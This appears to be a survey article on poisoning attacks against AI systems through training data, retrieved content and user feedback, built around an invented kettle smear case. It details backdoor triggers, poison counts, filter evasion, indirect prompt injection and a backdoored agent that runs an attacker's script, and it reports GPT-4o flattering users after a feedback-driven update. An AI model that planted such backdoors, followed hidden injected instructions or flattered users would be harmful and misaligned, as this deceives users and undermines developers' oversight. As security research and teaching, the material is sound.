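# Taxonomies of attacks on AI training data, retrieved content and feedback

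## How outside data reaches an AI system and what an attacker can change

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this from data, most of which comes from outside the company that builds the model. Strangers publish web pages, contractors and volunteers write example conversations, and users click on ratings. Many systems built around these models also search the web or a firm's own files before they answer. A person who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood, favour a product or misbehave on cue may therefore be able to do it by writing something where the system gets its data, without breaking into the developer's computers.

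Hostile data can reach an AI system by three routes: the data used to train the model, the content the system retrieves while answering, and the feedback the model continues to learn from. Researchers study these attacks in the field of adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems and leaves ordinary break-ins to conventional computer security.

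### One sentence on its way through the system

In an invented example, a competitor of the kettle maker Marlow puts a false sentence on a web page: "Marlow recalled its kettles in 2024 after two house fires."

The first step is collection by a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its archives away, saved 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between 7 and 20 August 2026, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Anyone who runs a website, posts in a forum or edits Wikipedia can add text that a crawler may save. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files (notes that site owners leave for language models) from its July crawl and found that a few contained commands aimed at the model.

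If a web page is taken down after a complaint, any saved copy remains. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes the same problem at Wikipedia, which distributes its text in periodic snapshots. Volunteers may correct a bad edit on the live site, but a training set built on a snapshot containing that edit keeps it for months or years. Attackers can also change content after a dataset is released, because some publishers release only a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content where the old page stood.

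Next, the developer cleans the collected data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists deduplication, quality filtering and tokenisation, which cuts text into tokens. Outsiders normally cannot change the data at this stage, but they can write text designed to pass through it. Filters are good at catching spam, gibberish and exact copies, but the kettle sentence is short, grammatical and plausible, so someone would have to check with Marlow to catch it. Hershkovitz argues that cleaning may even help the attacker, because it can remove small irregularities that would have revealed the tampering.

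Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it predicts each next token of the cleaned text a little better. The kettle sentence slightly changes those numbers, as do trillions of other tokens, but no file in the finished model contains the sentence. Whether the sentence changes any of the model's answers depends on things like how often similar claims appear and how little other information about Marlow is on the web. If it does, the change appears in every copy of the model, and the claim may carry over when other companies adapt the model for their own products.

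Removing the influence of bad records from a trained model, known as unlearning, is hard. Vassilev and colleagues describe two kinds. In exact unlearning, the developer removes the records and retrains the model from scratch or from a saved checkpoint. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the trained model's parameters to cancel the records' influence. This takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone, and attackers have recovered material that a model had supposedly unlearned. Both methods require someone to identify the bad records first.

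The later stages of training use far less data, so a sentence planted there by an attacker makes up a larger share of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes pre-training followed by "midtraining" on further text, an extension to longer documents, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 7B used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training, then 150 billion in midtraining and the long-document stage together. For another open model, the same paper reports 8 trillion tokens of pre-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training, roughly two hundred times fewer.

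Supervised fine-tuning shows the model sample requests with good replies, so that it learns to answer questions rather than just continue text. Staff and contractors write much of this material or generate it with other models, but the public also contributes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) borrows Olmo 3's recipe and reproduces its list of data sources. Of some 2.1 million examples, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. About one example in seven therefore began with someone the developer did not pay. Developers select and filter such collections, so a contribution may not be included. Marlow's competitor would want to submit a question about safe kettles with a reply that mentions the recall.

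The next stage is learning from preferences. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well with that second model. Newer methods learn from the pairs directly; Olmo 3's recipe uses about 150,000 of them. The people who can change this data are the raters, often crowd workers, and Hershkovitz warns that a dishonest rater who mixes honest labels with bad ones is hard to spot. A flaw introduced in fine-tuning or preference learning lasts as long as one from pre-training and reaches as many copies of the model, but it takes less work to repair, since the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the bad data and repeat only the shorter stage.

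Once the model is in service, the web page with the kettle sentence can reach it a second way, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, the system searches for documents relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. Anyone who can publish a page that the search tool finds can change what the model reads, and so can any employee who edits the company wiki that an office assistant consults. The effect lasts for one answer but recurs for each user who asks while the page still ranks. The operator can undo it by removing the page from the index, without retraining the model.

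Retrieval is also risky because a model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so it cannot reliably distinguish a document it should summarise from an instruction it should follow. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Memory increases the risk to the individual user. If an assistant stores "the user should avoid Marlow kettles" as a lasting note, the note affects that user's later sessions until someone deletes it, and the user may not know it exists.

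Finally, users rate the answers, and the ratings can feed the next round of training. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It later said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. This was not an attack, and OpenAI thought the clicks were only one of several likely causes. But any account holder can click, and the result reaches everyone who uses the next version. OpenAI rolled the update back, which was feasible because the fault was obvious and the older model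 was available. A subtler fault, such as a slight bias against one brand, would be harder to notice.

The routes also overlap. A page that misleads a search assistant may later be included in training data. Hershkovitz observes that an error that used to last for one answer then enters the model's parameters.

### The basic terms

The kettle case supplies an example for each of the terms that the literature uses most.

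| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Deliberately altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes | A competitor spreads the recall story over forums that crawlers visit |
| Model poisoning | Altering a model's parameters or training procedure directly, rather than its data | Someone tampers with an open model and uploads it under a nearly identical name |
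| Backdoor | A planted behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input | A shopping assistant compares kettles fairly unless the question mentions limescale, and then always picks the competitor's |
| Trigger | The word, phrase, style or topic that activates a backdoor | The word "limescale" |
| Retrieval poisoning | Planting or editing documents so that a system retrieves them and repeats or acts on them | A page headed "Are Marlow kettles safe?" that a search assistant finds and quotes |
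| Indirect prompt injection | Instructions hidden in content that a model reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them | A product review with a concealed line that orders AI assistants to leave Marlow out |
| Feedback manipulation | Submitting false ratings, preferences or corrections to a system that learns from them | Fifty accounts click thumbs-down whenever the chatbot recommends Marlow |
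| Poison rate | The share of the training data that the attacker controls | 100 planted pairs among 150,000 preference pairs, or 0.07% |
| Attack success rate | The share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker intended | 40 of 50 test questions bring up the false recall, or 80% |

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test cases it counts. Backdoor researchers usually count only inputs that contain the trigger, so a 90% rate doesn't measure how often real users would type that trigger. Hershkovitz notes that success is often a matter of degree for systems that generate text, and evaluators score how close an answer comes to what the attacker wanted. Retrieval studies sometimes report a separate rate for how often the system retrieves the poisoned documents, and the system can still answer correctly after retrieving them.

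### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can afford

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. It has four parts, and a claim that an attack works is hard to judge until all four are stated.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property each one violates. An attacker may want to make the system useless to others (availability), make it produce what he prefers (integrity), extract private information (privacy), or switch off the restrictions its owner placed on it (misuse). Marlow's competitor is attacking integrity, but he wants only one answer to be wrong. He would rather the chatbot stayed excellent at everything else, because people will believe the lie only if they trust the chatbot.

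An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. Grey-box knowledge is in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a commercial system, but researchers assume it to find out how bad the worst case is, and their results depend on that assumption.

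Access means the places where the attacker can write. He may control some training data, some of the documents that the system will fetch, or the model's own parameters, or he may have only a user account. A classic backdoor attack requires access twice, once to plant the behaviour and once to insert the trigger into an input. With language models, the attacker may not need the second step, because if the trigger is an ordinary topic, such as limescale, customers will type it themselves.

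An attacker's budget covers money, time, computing power, accounts and, above all, the amount of data they can plant. Hershkovitz puts the poison rate of efficient attacks at under 5 to 10% of a dataset, sometimes far below. The same percentage can mean very different amounts of data. Five per cent of Common Crawl's August archive would be 107 million pages, while five per cent of Olmo 3's preference pairs would be 7,500. There is evidence that for large models the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, in which case poisoning the web crawl would take far fewer pages than a percentage-based estimate would give.

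### Covert from whom?

In one of two senses of the word, a covert attack is hidden from the developer who inspects the data. Clean-label poisoning tries to achieve this by altering examples so that each still looks correctly labelled to a human reviewer. The size of a dataset can have much the same effect even when the attacker doesn't disguise the changes, because nobody reads all of a dataset with two billion pages.

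An attack may also be hidden from the user who reads the answer. The chatbot reports the false recall in its usual fluent prose, among accurate remarks about wattage and capacity, and nothing shows that a competitor wrote it. A link to the source would help if the user followed it.

An attack can be hidden from users but visible to developers, or the reverse. Any developer who looks can see a smear page on the open web, yet the page can fool every user who sees only the summary. Subtle poison that wrecks a model's general ability might get past reviewers, but users would notice the damage within minutes. Developers also can't rely on testing the finished model instead of reading the data. According to Hershkovitz, effective attacks leave accuracy on clean test data within about 1% of the original, and a backdoor does not show up in any test that lacks its trigger.

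### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy of attacks names them and sorts them into classes. Its most basic use is to give people a shared vocabulary, which they do not yet have. Hershkovitz uses "data poisoning" for tampering with training sets, ready-made models and the collections that a system searches, while Vassilev and colleagues use it only for tampering with training data. A buyer using Hershkovitz's definition and a supplier using the narrower one could agree that a product resists data poisoning but mean different sets of attacks.

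Chen and colleagues map threats to stages in the data's life, with poisoning mainly at pre-training and fine-tuning and prompt injection at deployment. A security team can also use such a map as a checklist. It may find, for example, that it vets its training data carefully but lets every employee edit the wiki that its assistant quotes.

Two attacks can both count as data poisoning and still need different defences. The publisher of a dataset can release a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each listed page, so that anyone who downloads the page later can check whether it has changed. This protects against someone who buys a lapsed domain and replaces the page's content, but not against text planted on the page before the publisher computed the hash.

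Finally, a common scheme lets people compare incidents. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a case at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, in which somebody submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. Vassilev and colleagues list it alongside two other cases: Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in under a day in 2016, and the millions of emails that spammers sent to retrain Gmail's filter. Although the products differ, in all three cases the attackers created the poisoned data after the system's release and relied on the system learning from the data it received.

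## Poisoning the data a model is trained on

Poisoned data affects a model only if someone trains on it, and for years most researchers assumed that someone would. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large literature starts from an attacker who can already edit the training set, and describes two cheap ways an attacker could gain that ability.

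### Lapsed domains and timed edits

In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys lapsed domains that a dataset's list of web addresses still points to. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, lists 408 million image addresses with a caption for each. Publishers of such lists don't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so users download them from the original sites. A user who does so two years after the list was compiled may receive a different image from the one the publisher saw.

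An attacker compares the published list with the domains for sale, buys the ones that host the most listed images per dollar, puts altered pictures at the old addresses and waits for the next download. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of this for ten datasets. Sixty dollars a year or less would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each one, which for LAION-400M means about 40,000 images. For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014. Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under 1,000 dollars, because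 domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile the list.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning only an error page. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Altering 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the set, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a variant, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. They also looked for signs of a real attack and found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

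Frontrunning targets sites where an attacker can control a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random time rarely ends up in a training set. But Wikipedia's snapshots start on fixed dates and go through the articles in the same order at about the same pace. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour, so an attacker could edit the article shortly before then and leave the volunteers little time to revert the change.

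The team estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles, after allowing for edits that come too late and edits that volunteers catch in time. Estimates for other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers based these figures on public edit histories and changed nothing on the site. They expected a real attacker to achieve less because of rate limits and bans.

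Dataset practice has partly changed since then. Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, and the team added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still came without hashes. Enforcing the check would also discard many images. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions list, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly. Most of the other 1.8 million were probably just resized or re-encoded copies.

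For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and then applying the corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness.

Most of the text that language models learn from is stored when it is crawled, as in Common Crawl, so an attacker can't change it by buying a domain afterwards. He has to get his text onto a page before the crawler visits. He can publish his own sites, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does in bulk, or post on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that comment sections and other public discussion pages make the latter feasible across the web. Their HalfLife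 method estimates how much planted text survives crawling and cleaning.

Junk written for crawlers has reached a pre-training corpus at least once. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which generates an endless maze of meaningless pages. One of these pages turned up in FineWeb, a public pre-training corpus built from Common Crawl, with a timestamp that matches the crawl record to the second. A single page of nonsense does no harm to a model, but FineWeb's cleaning did not remove it.

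### Fine-tuning sets, hubs and hired writers

Fine-tuning data is scarcer than web text and developers guard it better, but an attacker who gains access to it can write both the request and the reply. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies fine-tuning datasets with many contributors. A dishonest contributor adds poisoned examples on a chosen topic, and the fine-tuned model then leaks proprietary examples from other contributors.

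Developers also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, but that researchers know less about how practical this is than about poisoning web data. Annotators who rate answers can also do damage, but their ratings reach the model as feedback.

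Public hubs such as Hugging Face let account holders upload datasets and trained models for others to build on, and a flaw in one upload can pass into everything derived from it. For example, Carlini and colleagues found that LAION-Aesthetics draws almost entirely on the larger LAION-2B-en, so anyone who poisons the larger dataset also poisons the smaller one. A downloaded model is harder to vet than a dataset because its files contain only parameters, and the user may never see the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) examines a version of this risk in which an openly downloadable agent, a model that can operate software tools, makes a hidden tool call when it meets a trigger.

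### The attacker's problem in symbols

Once the poison is in the set, what it does depends on training, which the attacker doesn't control. Researchers write his problem as an optimisation on two levels:

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{B}} \; A(\theta^{*}) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

The right-hand half describes what the developer does. $D_c$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $\cup$ merges them into one set. $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions on that merged set get worse. The developer trains the model to find the parameters with the smallest loss (the meaning of "arg min"), and $\theta^{*}$ is the result.

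The left half describes the attacker's choice. $A$ measures how well the finished model does what he wants, and he looks for the poison that maximizes this score. $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of poisons he could plant. For example, he might be able to plant at most 250 documents, or only pictures whose labels look right.

Solving this problem exactly would mean training a model on every candidate poison, which takes too much compute for a large language model. Attackers of language models therefore mostly guess, writing documents that display or describe the behaviour they want and relying on the model to learn it in training. For small classifiers, researchers can solve the full problem approximately, and the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists many attacks that do.

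The choice of $A$ determines the type of attack. If $A$ is the model's loss on ordinary text, the attack is degradation, which aims to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens of small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*).

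In the simplest theory, this damage grows with the square of the poisoned share $\varepsilon$. Clean training ends at a minimum of the loss, poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near a smooth minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured damage $\Delta$ did follow a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $C$ is a constant, but the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suspect that so much of what a model learns comes from rare examples that the assumption of a smooth minimum is wrong.

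In a targeted error, $A$ counts wrong answers to one particular question, and the model behaves normally elsewhere. The misclassified picture in the LAION-400M simulation and the false kettle recall are examples. A backdoor adds a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read handwritten digits and included in the training data images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label "7". The network is meant to read digits without the patch correctly and classify digits with it as 7.

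Anyone who looks at a patched 3 can see that its label is wrong. Clean-label poisoning instead uses examples whose labels look correct. In Poison Frogs, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists as a clean-label method, the attacker might start with a photograph of a dog and alter its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The alterations bring the network's internal representation of the photograph close to its representation of one particular fish. A reviewer would see a dog labeled "dog" and approve the photograph, but a network trained on it would classify that fish as a dog.

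### From a share of the data to 250 documents

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of poisoning during pre-training. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a fixed share of 0.1% coming from fake chats that displayed the behaviour they wanted the models to learn. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean fine-tuning and preference data, and checked which of four attacks survived.

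Three of the four attacks survived safety tuning. One used a trigger that made the models answer in gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Another used a trigger that made them repeat confidential instructions, and in models above a billion parameters it extracted more than a standard handwritten attack did. The third needed no trigger. It shifted the models' preferences between products and made them favour false statements, such as that California is larger than Texas. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not survive safety tuning. The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, was poisoned.

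Because every model saw the same 100 billion tokens, a given share of poison always meant the same amount, so the experiment couldn't show whether the share or the amount mattered. Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of computing power, so the larger models saw far more clean data. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

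Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The researchers gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text is noticeably broken at that point. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

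A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 per parameter), so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000. The table shows this calculation for all four model sizes. Its last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success required the same poisoned share of training data that worked in the smallest model.

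| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Because an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, developers become less safe as they train on more text. A bigger crawl gives attackers more places to write without increasing the amount they have to write. More text would make developers safer if the attack instead needed a fixed share of the training data. The fixed number makes sense if clean text never contains the trigger, because another billion clean documents would then improve the model's English without showing it the trigger followed by normal prose. Larger models also learn from fewer examples,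 which helps the attacker.

The same team got the same result in smaller experiments. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its pre-training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. Putting many poisoned examples in a single batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment) worked less well than spreading out the same number, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, to obey harmful requests when it saw a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

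The 250-document figure has limits. It applies to making a model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant and is useful mainly for sabotage. Souly and colleagues tested for this straight after pre-training and did not give those models the tuning that comes before release. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. They also put the documents directly into finished training sets, so an attacker may have to publish many more than 250 for that many to be included.

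### How far the fixed count extends

Later experiments with triggers have mostly confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies a lot. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 learned the hidden tool call, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Once poisoned examples outnumber harmless ones, the agent makes the call without the trigger, so the backdoor is no longer hidden. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, 100 poisoned examples stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

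Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pre-training data can make a finished agent do something harmful. They pre-trained models on 100 billion tokens containing 0.1% poison, then put them through clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to make agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

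The 4-billion-parameter agent did this on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing an AI company's name, which a user at that company might well type. It did so on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string hidden in the material it was reading. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often than these rates suggest. With the file-path trigger, the rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

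The same study suggests that 250 documents might achieve little when the behaviour is harder. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish at every model size, the backdoor fired on just 1.4% of prompts, which is far from reliable control. This was a single training run with the weaker, rare-string trigger, so the file-path trigger might do better.

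The result depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example as a note in a technical document, reached the 92.7%. Fake chats that demonstrated the rule, the format Zhang and colleagues had used, reached 3.2% with the same trigger. Hu and colleagues think that clean tuning overwrites an imitated response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

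### Phantom Transfer

The poison in these experiments contains visible signs, such as a strange string or a suspicious instruction. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a fine-tuning set with almost no such signs. They told one model, the teacher, to feel warmly about a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered some of the 52,000 everyday requests in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Next, they removed every answer that mentioned the target, using about 100 search patterns and a second model that rated each answer three times for any trace of fondness. The remaining answers seemed to teach only brevity. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher answered, "A software intermediary."

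Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. When the researchers asked these student models 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...", the students named the target far more often than students trained on clean data, which almost never did. The effect also transferred between different companies' models, but its strength varied. In one set of tests, a preference for Ronald Reagan appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3-14B and 6% of those from Gemma-4-12B.

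The researchers then tried eleven defences that inspect or alter the data, but none consistently stopped the transfer. They gave a reviewing model a full description of the attack, its target and sample texts, and had another model paraphrase every answer. They also trained a classifier on the poison itself, but it picked the right one of five categories only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The bias seems to lie in many small choices of wording across the whole set, so no single answer reveals it.

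However, the attack needs a large share of the dataset to be poisoned. Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, and when Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the proportion of poisoned ones. Two thousand poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This contradicts the fixed-count result and means that the threat from Phantom Transfer comes mainly from someone who supplies most of a fine-tuning set, such as the publisher of a popular dataset on a hub.

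The missing trigger may explain the disagreement. A general bias towards Britain should show in answers to many kinds of requests, so every clean answer to a similar request weakens it. Clean answers don't have this effect on a behaviour tied to a rare string. If that is right, the gibberish experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages would make a chatbot report the kettle recall as fact. The recall has no trigger, and it competes with all the other web pages about Marlow.

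Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names or no name to the training data, the second model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

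Their explanation is that the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which of them goes with German, and the model tends to link German to the task. The clean lists rule out the task, leaving the name. The digit network behaved the same way. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the rate at which the patch turned other digits into sevens from 9.8% to 60.5%.

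### Filtering, later training and audits

An attacker's documents first have to get through cleaning, and the best measurements of how many do come from tests of the protest tools. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran archived pages through rebuilt versions of two cleaning pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the Nepenthes maze pages. A pipeline for code kept 93.6% of the output of Poison Fountain, a project that feeds crawlers subtly broken programs, although an audit found defects in 66.5% of the sample. The filters check surface features of a text, so broken code can pass if it looks like normal code. At those rates, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take about 8,300 pages of maze-like nonsense or 267 pages of plausible code.

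Gibberish of the kind in the 250-document experiment might fare as badly as the maze. Zhang and colleagues expected perplexity filters to catch some of it but to miss false beliefs written in fluent English. Deduplication has few duplicates to remove when a language model writes the poison, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, who combined 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 document styles to get 500,000 combinations.

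Later training on clean data weakens some backdoors but not others. The backdoor that made Pythia switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pre-training, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The 2024 harmful-answers backdoor disappeared during safety tuning. The file-path backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter agent did not fade. It fired on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

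Some developers go further and train a new model on the old one's outputs, a method called distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested this on image classifiers. When the trigger was an artificial mark, distillation on clean images cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to almost zero. The backdoor survived when the attacker instead relabelled images that shared some natural property, leaving the pixels unchanged. That backdoor used features that the network also needs for ordinary pictures.

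Testing the finished model takes little effort but easily misses a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. In *SilentCall*, the training loss did not reveal the backdoor either. Draganov and colleagues had more success with audits that ask a model directly about its loyalties or have it complete a sentence such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but less often when the model's preference appeared only after a password.

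The dilution results are a problem for auditors who test one dataset at a time. A developer could train a trial model on a suspect set, see nothing unusual, approve the set, and then create the backdoor by mixing the set with clean data of the same type. Clarke and colleagues warn of this risk. To detect the backdoor, a trial run would need to use the final mixture.

Since no check on the data is reliable, Hu and colleagues recommend tracking where training text comes from and restricting what the finished agent may do. Whatever the trigger was, the agent has to run a command to do harm, so the operator can require approval for risky commands or confine the agent to an isolated machine. These restrictions don't help with a chatbot that has learned to prefer one brand of kettle, because it is allowed to recommend kettles.

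## Planting content for a system to retrieve

Text planted in a source that a system searches can change the system's answers as soon as the search tool indexes it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. The attacker can also check whether the planted text worked by asking the system a question.

### How a system chooses what to read

Much of the work of retrieval happens before anyone asks a question. The operator splits each document into passages, for example of 100 words, and runs every passage through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a question comes in, the system turns it into a vector as well and gives every passage a score:

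$$s(Q, T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

$Q$ is the question, $T$ is a passage, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are their encoders, which may be the same network. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how alike two vectors are. A common choice is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The system ranks the passages by score and gives the top $k$ to the language model along with the question. Some systems score passages by shared keywords instead of vectors. A system may also add a reranker, a slower model that compares the best candidates with the question and reorders them before the system takes the top $k$.

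For example, a customer might ask a shopping assistant with $k = 5$, "Are Marlow kettles safe?" Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, but the invented ones here contain only two, which measure how much the text is about Marlow and how much it is about safety. The question's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for Marlow's own safety page is (0.83, 0.56), so the page scores 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.95. Marlow's competitor has planted three texts that mention the false recall.

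| Rank | Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted page headed "Are Marlow kettles safe?" | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 |
| 2 | A consumer group's safety tests of kettles | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.96 |
| 3 | Marlow's own safety page | (0.83, 0.56) | 0.95 |
| 4 | Planted forum comment about kettle fires | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| 5 | Magazine review of a Marlow kettle | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.90 |
| 6 | General advice on kitchen fires | (0.10, 0.99) | 0.85 |
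| 7 | Marlow's online shop | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| 8 | Planted article about Marlow's finances | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.75 |

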